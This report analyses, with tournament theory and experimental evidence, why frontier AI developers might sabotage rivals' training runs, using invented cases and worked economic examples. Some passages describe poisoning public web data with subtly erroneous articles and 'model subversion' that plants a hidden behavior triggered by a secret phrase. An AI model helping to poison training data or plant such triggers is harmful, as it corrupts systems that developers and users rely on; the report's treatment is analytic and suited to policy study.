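# Incentives for AI Developers to Sabotage Competitors' Training, and What Tournament Theory Predicts

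## How AI developers compete, and what counts as sabotage

Sabotage of a competitor's AI training means making a rival's model worse, later or more expensive to build. The saboteur gives something up to do this and does not improve its own model. This report concerns sabotage among frontier developers, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the best level yet reached. Economists have studied sabotage since the 1980s, mostly among employees who compete for a promotion. Their main tool is tournament theory, the study of competitions in which reward depends on rank and not only on one's own output. In such a competition, a contestant can get ahead by working harder or by holding someone else back. Frontier developers also compete for rank, and they sell each other many of the things they need to build a model, which gives them unusual opportunities to do harm.

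### What a training run needs

A training run is the process in which a model learns from data over weeks or months, using many chips at once. At the start, the model is a very large set of numbers that produces gibberish. A program feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. After trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program. Developers call this stage pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, they train the model further on selected examples and on tasks where software or another model scores its answers. Training on scored tasks is called reinforcement learning.

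Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips over 54 days, and training runs have grown since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

Runs have also become longer. In a sample of 38 frontier models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months (90% interval six to fourteen) are not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer could start later and train a better model for the same money. Epoch AI also estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer whose run is delayed by three months finishes when competitors can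 get roughly 30% more from the same computing power. A saboteur may therefore gain just by delaying a run.

Epoch AI found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that, at the companies it examined, most of the computing power spent on research went to work other than final training runs. Sabotage could therefore set a rival back by ruining its experiments as well as its final model.

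All this work depends on data, on chips and cloud services, on staff, and on other developers' models.

Pre-training data comes largely from the public web. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that someone could tamper with it without any access to the developer, but could not control what gets past the developer's filters. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker would need an insider to tamper with it. Private data is also a competitive asset. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists it among the advantages of the American incumbents, and of Alibaba and Tencent in China.

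Chips are where developers depend on each other most visibly. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three build AI products of their own, and all three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported, Anthropic warned that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could learn from its orders how the business runs. It also rents from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which develops the competing Grok models. Either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice once initial terms expire in January and March 2027, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Ninety days is more than Meta needed for its 54-day run, but far less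 than the nine months that Epoch AI regards as the useful maximum. Nor is it easy to move house halfway through. A very large run ties up a company's chips for months, and spreading it over several data centers makes it less efficient, as the AI publication Transformer explains in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Staff choose the data, decide which methods to test and notice when a run has gone wrong. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists talent, hardware and data centers among the things developers spend billions on. Much of what researchers know is never written down, especially which ideas failed, so a developer that loses a team probably loses time even if it keeps every file.

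Other developers' models are the least obvious input. Engineers use them as tools to write code or analyze results, and a company may well rely on a model that a competitor runs. Developers also use them for distillation, in which they put many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers, and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from Alibaba. Developers can also use the teacher to grade answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used Claude to grade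 answers against a rubric and had used the grades as scores for reinforcement learning.

Frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, which is legitimate. Distilling a competitor's model is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict it in their terms of service. People disagree about how much a competitor gains from it. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering and better algorithms. There are technical reasons to favor the second view. Distillation does not remove the need for advanced computing power, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that a model that merely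 imitates another's behavior tends to do badly on long tasks.

### What developers compete for

AI developers compete first for customers, whose spending funds the other things they compete for. Customers respond to both quality and price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) linked Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with others in practical use. Matt Rogers, co-founder of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

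Developers that win customers also attract capital, sometimes by contract. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in further financing, and Zinner reports that access to it depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity. A developer that releases a model late could therefore lose sales and then financing. Researchers are the other scarce resource, since the same small group can work for any of the leading companies. Many presumably prefer a company that is winning and has chips to spare.

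An early lead is also valuable. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI development, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that is raising money has reasons to dramatize its plans. But if the claim is even partly right, a lead grows because the better model helps build the next one, and delaying a rival gains a developer more than the length of the delay. Developers that are behind are under pressure to catch up, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper on defenses against copying, describes distillation as a low-risk way for them to do so after a leading company's release.

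Ranking higher increases these rewards, but none of them goes entirely to the company in first place. Several developers earn large revenues at the same time, and a second-best model can sell well if it is cheap.

### A definition

"Sabotage" used to mean workers deliberately doing less than they could, and in 1921 the economist Thorstein Veblen defined it as the "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency". The modern economic sense comes from *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989), which defines sabotage as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the ..." (quoted in *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015). Lazear argued that employers may do well to keep pay differences small, because workers rewarded relative to their colleagues have a reason to be uncooperative.

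With companies in place of workers, this is almost usable as it stands. Four conditions make it precise enough to apply to AI developers:

- The actor is a competitor of the company it harms.
- The act lowers the rival's output.
- The act costs the actor something.
- The act does not improve the actor's own product.

Output here means a usable model at a given date for a given sum, so a model that is late, too expensive or less capable counts as lower output. Chowdhury and Gürtler count the expense of hiding sabotage and the punishment if it is discovered as costs, so sabotage can be costly even if the act itself costs nothing. This condition is easy to meet, but it makes sabotage an economic decision, because the saboteur has to think the act is worth its cost.

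Lazear's wording does not contain the last condition. It comes from a distinction in *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) between productive effort, which raises a contestant's own chances without affecting what others can do, and destructive effort, which reduces what others can do. Without this condition, the definition would cover most ordinary business. A developer that buys chips leaves fewer for everyone else, and a developer that hires a good engineer deprives another company of one. Many real acts combine both kinds of effort. For those, it helps to ask whether the act would still have been worth doing if it had not harmed the rival.

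"Lowers" also needs a baseline. The sensible one is what the rival would have had if the actor had left it alone or, where the two have a contract, had delivered what it promised. Several disputes about what to call sabotage are about which baseline to use.

### What the definition leaves out

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which theft violates, from integrity, which tampering violates, and Banerjee applies the distinction to AI. A thief who takes a rival's training code leaves the rival's model as good as it was and improves the thief's own, so theft falls outside the definition of sabotage on two counts. Copying by distillation falls outside it for the same reasons. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is accurate,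 they broke Anthropic's terms and Anthropic may have lost customers, but Claude worked as well as before. Banerjee also divides tampering into model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and model subversion, which plants a specific hidden behavior in it, such as a response to a secret phrase. Subversion can give the attacker control of the model, whereas sabotage gives the attacker a weaker competitor.

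An open refusal to sell is not sabotage either. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and gives national security as its reason. Chinese developers would be better off with access, but they are no worse off than if Anthropic did not exist. They also know that Claude is unavailable to them and can buy or build something else. Some economists define sabotage more broadly. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat it as the opposite of help, and cite as evidence a survey in which Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. That definition makes sense inside a firm, where helping colleagues is part of the job, but competing companies owe each other no help unless they have promised it.

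Defense against unauthorized copying is much harder to distinguish from sabotage. Suppose a developer detects an account that is harvesting answers for distillation and alters the answers so that a model trained on them learns less, a practice known as anti-distillation. Taken literally, this meets all four conditions for sabotage. But the copier had no right to the answers, so the relevant comparison is with not having copied them. If it learns nothing from the altered answers, it is no worse off, and the defense is not sabotage. The defense becomes sabotage if the altered answers leave the copier's model worse than if it had never copied, or if the developer also gives them to a rival that pays for the service and keeps to the terms.

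In practice a developer may not know whether a customer is copying its model or using it legitimately. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defenses against such copying, a single copying request looks the same as a legitimate one. Anthropic says that copiers can be recognized by their pattern of requests, since variations of the same request arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. But it also describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A defense triggered by the reseller's traffic could easily affect those customers too. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of the answers only for users whom the developer judges illegitimate, so it depends on that judgment being right. The method in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* avoids some of this difficulty.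 In tests on language and image models, it made student models worse while ordinary users still received high-quality answers. Penalties also depend on identifying copiers. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) shows in an economic model that a large enough penalty deters copying completely, provided that the developer can detect it reliably.

Activists and states fail the first condition. Someone who damages a data center to slow AI down doesn't win customers by doing so. Chowdhury and Gürtler similarly distinguish sabotage, which people commit for material gain, from punishment and nastiness. The US government's limits on chip sales to China lower Chinese developers' output and are meant to limit what they can do, but the government does not compete with them for users. Companies can blur this boundary by asking governments to act, and Anthropic has publicly supported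 the chip controls. Such lobbying is open, and the state still makes the decision, so it is closer to trade politics than to sabotage.

### Open and covert harm

Sabotage can be done openly. In the 1890s John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company employed men to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into canceling their orders. Amegashie notes that sabotage is typically illegal and hidden, but that some of it, such as negative campaigning in elections, is neither. An act can also be secret without being sabotage, as with the copying campaigns that Anthropic described, which relied on concealment throughout.

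Covert degradation is sabotage designed so that the rival does not notice it or cannot tell it from ordinary failure. A developer that trains for sixty days on subtly faulty machines loses the sixty days and the money, and may never learn why, because runs also go wrong for innocent reasons. If it had learned on the first day that its supplier would not deliver, it would have lost only the time it took to find another. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

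### Five invented cases

In the first example, a developer pays contractors to publish thousands of technical articles containing small errors, hoping that a rival's next model will learn from them. The developer is a competitor, it spends money, and its own model gains nothing (it has to avoid training on the articles itself). Experiments would have to show whether the articles get through the rival's filters and reduce its output. The scheme is covert sabotage if they do and a failed attempt if they don't.

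A developer might instead buy exclusive rights to an archive of chemistry data that a rival was about to license, announce the purchase, and never train on the data. This meets every condition for sabotage, even though the developer conceals nothing except perhaps its motive. It differs from a refusal to sell because the rival would have had the archive if the developer had done nothing. Once the developer uses the data to train its own model, the last condition fails and the purchase becomes ordinary competition.

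If a rich developer cuts its prices below cost and a poorer rival loses so many customers that it cancels its next training run, the price cut is not sabotage under this definition. It fails the last condition because a lower price makes the developer's own product more attractive. It meets the other conditions, since the developer is a competitor, the cut is expensive, and the rival's output falls. Competition lawyers call this predatory pricing and apply separate tests to it.

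A cloud company that also trains its own models might promise a rival machines of a certain speed and quietly supply slower ones. This is a borderline case of sabotage. The company is a competitor, it lowers the rival's output below what it promised, and it risks refunds and its reputation. The last condition of the strict definition, that the company's own product does not improve, depends on where the fast machines went. If they stand idle, this is sabotage, and rather close to Veblen's old meaning of the word. If the company uses them to train its own model, it has broken its contract and favored itself, but the strict definition does not apply because its own product has improved. The rival sees the same slow machines either way. It may also find it hard to leave. Zinner reports that Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft require minimum payments however much it uses,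 and that it can end an agreement only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A customer with such terms would have to prove the machines were slow before it could act.

Finally, a developer might hire away the team that runs a rival's training and give it nothing to do. The hiring is public, the researchers moved by choice, and in many places no law forbids it. Yet all four conditions hold, because a competitor has lowered a rival's output, paid very large salaries to do so, and gained nothing for its own model. The case is borderline because the team is rarely completely idle. It may give advice, or the developer may say that it is keeping the team for a project next year, and any useful work the team does weakens the case under the last condition. One way to judge is to ask what the developer would have offered the same people if they had come from a university.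 If it would have offered the same, it wanted their work, but if it would have offered far less, the difference is roughly what it was willing to pay to harm the rival.

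## How prizes for rank reward harming a rival

A developer's incentive to harm a rival depends on how much more it earns by finishing ahead. Economists first worked this out for employees. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a vice-president's salary can triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. They treated the president's salary as a prize that gives every vice-president a reason to work hard in the years before the promotion. The company can award it by judging only who did best, which is often easier than measuring how much each person contributed.

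### The model, step by step

Suppose two equally good developers, A and B, are each about to train a model. We can measure output in months of progress, so a developer one month ahead has today what its rival will have in a month. In Lazear and Rosen's model, output is effort plus luck. Effort is whatever the developer pays for and controls, such as researchers and chips. Luck is everything else, such as whether a promising method works at large scale. The developer with the higher output receives a large prize, W1, and the other receives a smaller one, W2, regardless of the margin. The difference between the prizes, W1 − W2, is the prize spread.

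Lazear later added sabotage, which subtracts from the other contestant's output:

A's output = A's effort − B's sabotage + A's luck

B's output = B's effort − A's sabotage + B's luck

A wins if its output is higher than B's. Rearranging the two lines shows that this happens when

(A's effort + A's sabotage) − (B's effort + B's sabotage) > B's luck − A's luck

In the formula for A's chance of winning, A's effort and A's sabotage are added together, so gaining a month raises that chance exactly as much as setting B back a month.

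How much a month is worth depends on luck. Let g(0) stand for what one extra month of lead adds to the chance of winning when the contestants are level. If g(0) is 0.10, a developer that gets one month ahead raises its chance from 50% to about 60%. (Formally, g is the probability density of the difference between the two contestants' luck, and g(0) is its height at zero. If each contestant's luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, g(0) equals 1/(2σ√π).) An extra month therefore brings in g(0) times the prize spread, whether it comes from effort or from sabotage. A developer keeps adding effort as long as the next month of it costs less than that, and the same goes for sabotage. Economists call the cost of the next unit the marginal cost, and between equals both developers stop where

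marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage = g(0) × (W1 − W2)

In this model, a developer with excellent engineers has as much reason to sabotage as one with mediocre engineers. Better engineers lower the cost of productive effort, so the developer puts in more of it, but it still gains from another month of sabotage whenever that month costs less than g(0) times the prize spread.

Prizes affect sabotage only through the gap between them. If the market for AI grows so that winner and loser each earn $50 billion more, neither has any new reason to harm the other. Lazear and Rosen point out that the level of the prizes affects only whether contestants enter. A wider gap raises both effort and sabotage. Both fall when luck plays a larger part in the result, because a month's lead is then less likely to decide it.

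### An example with invented figures

Suppose the difference between the two developers' luck has a standard deviation of four months, so luck alone puts one of them ahead by less than four months in about two races out of three. Then g(0) is about 0.10 per month, and delaying the rival by one month raises a developer's chance of winning by about ten percentage points. If the winner earns $100 billion more than the loser, that delay is worth about $10 billion. The developer would pay at most that much for a month's delay that was certain to work and stay secret, and less if there were any risk of being caught.

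The amount of sabotage depends on its cost. Suppose that delaying a rival by one month costs $2 billion, two months $8 billion, and in general $2 billion times the square of the number of months. The marginal cost then reaches $10 billion a month at two and a half months, for a total of $12.5 billion. Both developers make the same calculation, so each spends $12.5 billion, finishes two and a half months late, and still has an even chance of winning. A developer that stopped alone would save $12.5 billion, but its chance of winning would fall to about 27%, which would cost it $23 billion on average. If both stopped, each would save $12.5 billion and still have an even chance of winning.

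When two equally matched developers both work harder, their chances of winning stay the same, just as when both sabotage each other. But the extra work produces better models for customers, while sabotage delays both models and benefits nobody.

If the spread in this example falls to $50 billion, a month's delay is worth $5 billion, and each developer stops at a month and a quarter of sabotage, costing about $3 billion. Doubling the standard deviation of luck to 8 months has the same effect. Halving it to 2 months leaves the model with no stable answer. Each developer would be expected to double its sabotage to five months, at a cost of $50 billion, which is all that an even chance at $100 billion is worth. A developer would do slightly better to give up, but its rival could then cut back too, which would give the first a reason to resume. Lazear and Rosen noticed the problem in their own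 version and wrote that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor".

### A smaller spread, and what it costs

Lazear's advice to keep pay differences small follows from the condition, since a narrower gap reduces sabotage. Managers often defend equal pay by saying it prevents conflict among staff. Lazear took seriously the objection that better workers may resent equal pay, but still concluded that some narrowing is efficient.

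A smaller prize spread reduces effort as well as sabotage, and simple cost curves show how large this trade-off can be. Without sabotage, the employer in Lazear and Rosen's model does best with a spread that makes one more unit of output worth as much to a worker as to the company. If workers can sabotage each other, and the marginal cost of sabotage rises three times as steeply as that of effort, the best spread is half as large and workers put in half the effort. Keeping the full spread would be worse, because the combined cost of effort and sabotage would use up the whole value of what the workers produced. If the two marginal costs rise equally steeply, the best spread is zero.

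AI developers have no employer who could make this adjustment. Customers and investors set the gap between the rewards for leading and trailing without intending to, and nobody has asked whether it is the right size. Governments could try to reduce it, but developers would then also put less effort into whatever benefits the leading model provides.

### Laboratory and football evidence

The most direct test of the model is a laboratory experiment in which the researchers could see every act of sabotage. For *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of four, with one employer and three workers, for 30 rounds. In each round the employer chose a total wage bill and a prize spread of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 talers, the experiment's currency. Each worker then chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage, and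 paid for both. Each unit of sabotage removed one unit of output from each of the other two workers. The computer added a random number to each worker's output, and the worker with the highest output won.

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, but less than the theory predicts, and effort fell further short. For every 100 talers of spread, effort rose by 11 units instead of the predicted 29, and sabotage rose by 4.1 instead of 8.3. Because the sabotage destroyed much of what the extra effort produced, output rose by only 3 units per 100 talers, against a prediction of 12.5.

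A higher total wage bill led workers to put in more effort, apparently to repay the employer's generosity, but did not change how much they sabotaged each other. This fits the idea that sabotage depends on the gap between prizes rather than the general level of reward.

When the employer paid everyone the same, workers had nothing to gain from sabotage but still chose 5.7 units of it on average, compared with 11 when there was a prize. People evidently do some harm to each other for reasons outside the model. The employers also chose the spreads themselves, so a worker who saw a large one may have been reacting to the kind of person who would choose it rather than to the spread itself. The stakes were small too, with the largest spread worth 96 euro cents a round.

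Two variations of the experiment help show how far the result might apply to companies. In the main version, the instructions used neutral language and workers chose two numbers. When the instructions called the second number "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Most of that drop came when no prize was at stake. With a prize, sabotage fell only from 11 to 9.9, a difference that could be chance. In the other variation, the four players could send each other messages, and sabotage fell to 4.4. Employers and workers often agreed on high, equal pay in return for hard work. The benefit disappeared in the last round, when nobody had future rounds to protect. Developers also compete repeatedly, which should help, but a developer that expects the next model to decide the race permanently is in much the same position as a player in the last round.

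The students who played employers seem to have understood Lazear's point on their own. They offered a prize in about 85% of rounds when sabotage was impossible, but in only 59% when it was possible. Harbring and Irlenbusch also describe an experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and David Huffman in which a worker could destroy all of a competitor's output. Employers in that experiment also chose smaller prize spreads when sabotage was possible, and workers sabotaged less often when the spread was small.

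*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports an experiment that used real work rather than numbers chosen on a screen. For 30 minutes, 160 students prepared letters for a university department. They filled in each letter, printed it and addressed an envelope by hand. Every student earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in the tournament sessions the best of the eight people in the room earned a further $25. The students also counted and graded each other's envelopes, and in some of the tournament sessions these reports helped determine pay. A US Postal Service letter carrier then counted and graded everything independently, so the researchers knew who had lied. The averages per worker were as follows:

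| How workers earned their pay | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by fellow workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| With a $25 prize | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| With a $25 prize that fellow workers' reports could affect | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The prize raised production by about one envelope when fellow workers had no influence on it. When fellow workers did have influence, production fell by about two and a half envelopes, to less than people made without a prize. Workers also marked each other down by about two envelopes, and in nine cases reported that a competitor had made none.

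The simple model doesn't predict the fall in production. Between equals, the condition for effort contains only g(0) and the spread, so a contestant who expects sabotage should work just as hard as before. Carpenter and colleagues found that expectations accounted for the drop. Only 60% of workers in the sabotage sessions expected an honest count, and once the researchers controlled for expectations, the sessions had no remaining effect on quality-adjusted output. But they asked about expectations at the end, so some workers who had done badly may have blamed their colleagues. The result can also be reconciled with the model. If dishonest reports decide the winner, an extra envelope adds less to the chance of winning, which means g(0) falls. Dishonest reports also cut the ordinary pay for each envelope.

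This sabotage lowered the credit given for the envelopes without damaging them. For AI developers, that is closer to disparaging a rival's model to customers than to damaging its training run. A developer that expected sabotage to make its run fail might likewise invest less in the run, but the experiment can't show how much less.

Football offers a test with professionals and much larger rewards. Leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw. By 1995 almost all had moved to three points for a win to encourage attacking play, so turning a draw into a win earned two extra points instead of one. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, which shares its main title with the paper on the German experiment, compares teams' play before and after the change. To allow for other things that might have changed at the same time, such as refereeing, it also uses the same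 teams' matches in another competition whose rewards had stayed the same.

Teams attacked more, but they also sabotaged more, and the number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead brought on defenders and allowed their opponents fewer attempts to score. Attendance fell, and teams that used more sabotage drew smaller crowds at away games. The larger rewards harmed spectators too, as customers would be harmed if AI developers spent more on sabotaging each other. A review published by LSE of Palacios-Huerta's later book on football describes a significant rise in fouls and yellow cards in the Spanish league. del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010), in *The effect of incentives on sabotage*, studied the same rule change in Spain and found that teams in the lead committed more offenses that got a player sent off.

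It is debatable how much of this is sabotage. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta measured sabotage by the number of defenders and yellow cards. A good defender is surely doing productive work. Fouls are closer to sabotage, because they stop the other side without improving one's own play. Harbring and Irlenbusch also object that nobody outside a football club can observe its costs of effort and sabotage, so the results are hard to compare with the theory's numerical predictions. Still, the results point in the same direction as the laboratory experiments, and they come from professionals playing under a referee.

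None of these researchers varied the amount of luck, so their results don't test the prediction that luck discourages sabotage. There is much better evidence that a larger prize spread encourages it, at least among people who know how to harm each other and can do so without giving up much.

### Does AI pay by rank?

This matters for AI only if the leading developer earns much more than the one behind. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward monopoly. Because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, the average cost of an answer falls as the number of customers grows, and the largest company can undercut the others. One company can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can make one each. Chips, data and talented researchers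 are scarce, and being first brings advantages, though a company has to keep spending on marketing and distribution to hold on to them. Because such models may be useful in almost every industry, Vipra and Korinek wrote that "they may compete for the entire economy". If they are right, the spread between the prizes for first and second place is very large.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a popular model collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users, until a small early lead becomes impossible to catch. Such a contest would reward sabotage especially well at the start, when a lead of a few weeks could decide the outcome.

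Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think both arguments are wrong. Their main evidence is fast following, in which a company spends far less than the leader to release a model about as good as the leader's was six months earlier. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a clearly better model, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib agree but answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods.

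They expect fast following to continue, partly because better methods keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Each improvement at the top also requires a much larger increase in computing power than the one before, so a company can get close to the leader's level for a small fraction of what the leader spends. They argue that user data matters less now that developers rely on reinforcement learning, where progress depends more on building good practice tasks than on collecting users' conversations.

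The history since 2023 supports Goldstein and Salib more than Vipra and Korinek. Vipra and Korinek wrote when OpenAI was the clear market leader, but by Goldstein and Salib's account, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each since had a plausible claim to the best model. OpenAI and Anthropic also overtook Google, even though Google had the money, the computers and the key invention in 2017. Still, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Vipra and Korinek also expected intense competition behind the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib agree that only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

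Fast following matters for sabotage mainly because it can narrow the spread between the winner's and loser's prizes. It raises the loser's prize because a follower can win customers without ever being first. It also lowers the winner's prize, because the leader can charge a high price only for what cheaper models cannot yet do. The second effect is probably stronger, since many of the followers' models are free and earn little revenue by themselves.

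Some of the money in AI does not depend directly on rank. Amazon, for example, has tied financing for Anthropic to computing milestones, and Google has tied its financing partly to Anthropic's revenue. Milestone payments don't depend on how competitors do, so they give a company no reason to harm a rival. Financing tied to revenue can give it a reason, because a company can also raise its revenue by making a competitor's product worse.

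Now suppose the lead is short, and the leader earns an extra $2 billion a month (again an invented figure) for six months, until the followers catch up. The spread is then $12 billion instead of $100 billion. If luck matters as much as before, delaying a close rival for first place by a month is worth $1.2 billion instead of $10 billion.

But fast following also creates a motive that the tournament model leaves out, because in that model the margin of victory doesn't matter. In AI, a leader that can charge high prices only until a follower arrives gains from every month that the follower is late. If there is just one follower, delaying it by a month earns the leader another $2 billion, which in this example is more than a month's delay is worth in the race for first place. Luck also no longer weakens the incentive to sabotage, since the leader has already won and is only extending its lead.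 With several followers the motive is much weaker, because the leader would have to delay all of them to keep its prices up. Goldstein and Salib name Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen among the fast followers, so harming any one of them would do the leader little good.

Their argument is weakest if having a lead helps a developer extend it, as Anthropic's core plan assumes in Mowshowitz's reading. A follower six months behind does well as long as a six-month lead is worth about the same every year. If leads grow, the leader may be nine months ahead by the time the follower reaches the leader's old position, and the gap then widens further. For sabotage, whether developers believe the assumption matters more than whether it is correct, because a company decides how much delaying a rival by a month is worth before anyone knows how the race will end.

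## Which rivals are attacked, by whom and when

A developer with more than one rival has to choose which to sabotage, and the rivals it leaves alone benefit from the harm without contributing to it. This changes how much each developer gains from sabotage.

### The number of rivals

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied interest groups that lobby for the same favor. Each group can promote its own case, which helps only itself, or damage a particular competitor's. Sabotage helps every group except the victim, but the saboteur alone puts in the effort. Konrad concluded that sabotage happens mainly when there are few contestants.

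Suppose n equally good developers compete for one prize, so that each has a chance of 1/n. If one of them drops out, the chance of each survivor rises by

1/(n − 1) − 1/n = 1/(n(n − 1))

With two developers, removing the rival raises the saboteur's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. With five, it raises that chance only from 20% to 25%, and the other three survivors gain a combined 15 percentage points without sabotaging anyone. If the winner earns $100 billion more than each loser, as in the earlier invented example, removing a rival is worth $50 billion in the first case and $5 billion in the second.

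The same logic applies to small delays. Between two equal developers, delaying the rival by a month is worth as much as gaining a month of progress. Among five, a month of progress helps against all four rivals, but delaying one rival helps only against that one, so the delay is worth a quarter as much. If the four developers that Goldstein and Salib count as contenders for the best model were equally strong, delaying one of them by a month would be worth a third as much as a month of progress. Sabotage could still be worthwhile, but only if it cost much less than research.

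This protection depends on each attack hitting a single rival. Misleading text on the public web could end up in several developers' training data, which would leave fewer unaffected rivals to share the benefit. In an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, each act of sabotage hit all of a player's opponents, and the number of contestants made no difference to the amount of sabotage.

The largest field study seems at first to contradict Konrad. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, analyzed 38 million ratings from Threadless, a website where designers enter T-shirt designs in weekly contests and rate each other's work from zero to five stars. The average contest had 407 entries, so by Konrad's argument hardly anyone should have sabotaged rivals. To detect sabotage, the researchers compared each person's ratings in weeks when they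 had an entry with their ratings in weeks when they did not. They also compared competitors' and outsiders' ratings of the same design.

Competitors were more likely to give zero stars in larger contests. But the difference between the smallest and largest contests was less than one percentage point, and even in the largest, competitors gave slightly fewer zeros on average than outsiders did. A zero-star rating is anonymous and takes one click, so even a tiny gain can justify it. Harming a training run presumably takes far more effort, so Konrad's argument should fit AI developers better than T-shirt designers.

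### The strength of rivals

Developers differ in strength, so their rivals have reason to prefer some targets to others. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) models employees competing for promotion and finds that abler employees suffer more attacks, so the best candidate may not have the best chance of promotion.

A simple example shows why. Suppose developers A, B, C and D have winning chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in proportion to their strength. If B removes A, its own chance becomes 30 out of the remaining 60, or 50%, which is a gain of 20 points. Removing C would gain it 7.5 points, and removing D only 3.3. In general, a developer with chance p that removes a rival with chance q gains

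pq/(1 − q)

The formula also shows who has most reason to attack. A's best target is B, whose removal would gain it 17 points. A is the best target for both C and D, but C would gain 13 points and D less than 7, because most of a removed rival's share goes to the strongest remaining developers.

In a contest between two, the weaker side gains more from removing its opponent. If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning and the weaker side 40%, removing the opponent raises the stronger side's chance by 40 percentage points and the weaker side's by 60.

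That may explain why field studies disagree about who commits sabotage. Amegashie describes a study of 1,422 fights at judo world championships, before and after a 2009 rule change that reduced the consequences of unfairly breaking up an opponent's attack. Weaker fighters used such tactics more, mostly against stronger ones. Christian Deutscher and colleagues found a similar pattern in German professional football, where Riedl and colleagues note that weaker contestants were more likely to commit sabotage. Deutscher and colleagues argue that a strong team gains more from playing well, so it has less use for fouls. But only two sides compete at a time in both sports, whereas hundreds of designers competed at once on Threadless. There, the most able designers were both the main culprits and the main victims. They were up to 4.5% more likely to give another top designer zero stars when they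 were competing themselves. *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, by Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004), studied unequal contestants in the laboratory. Amegashie reports that the high-ability players sabotaged each other more than they sabotaged the weaker players.

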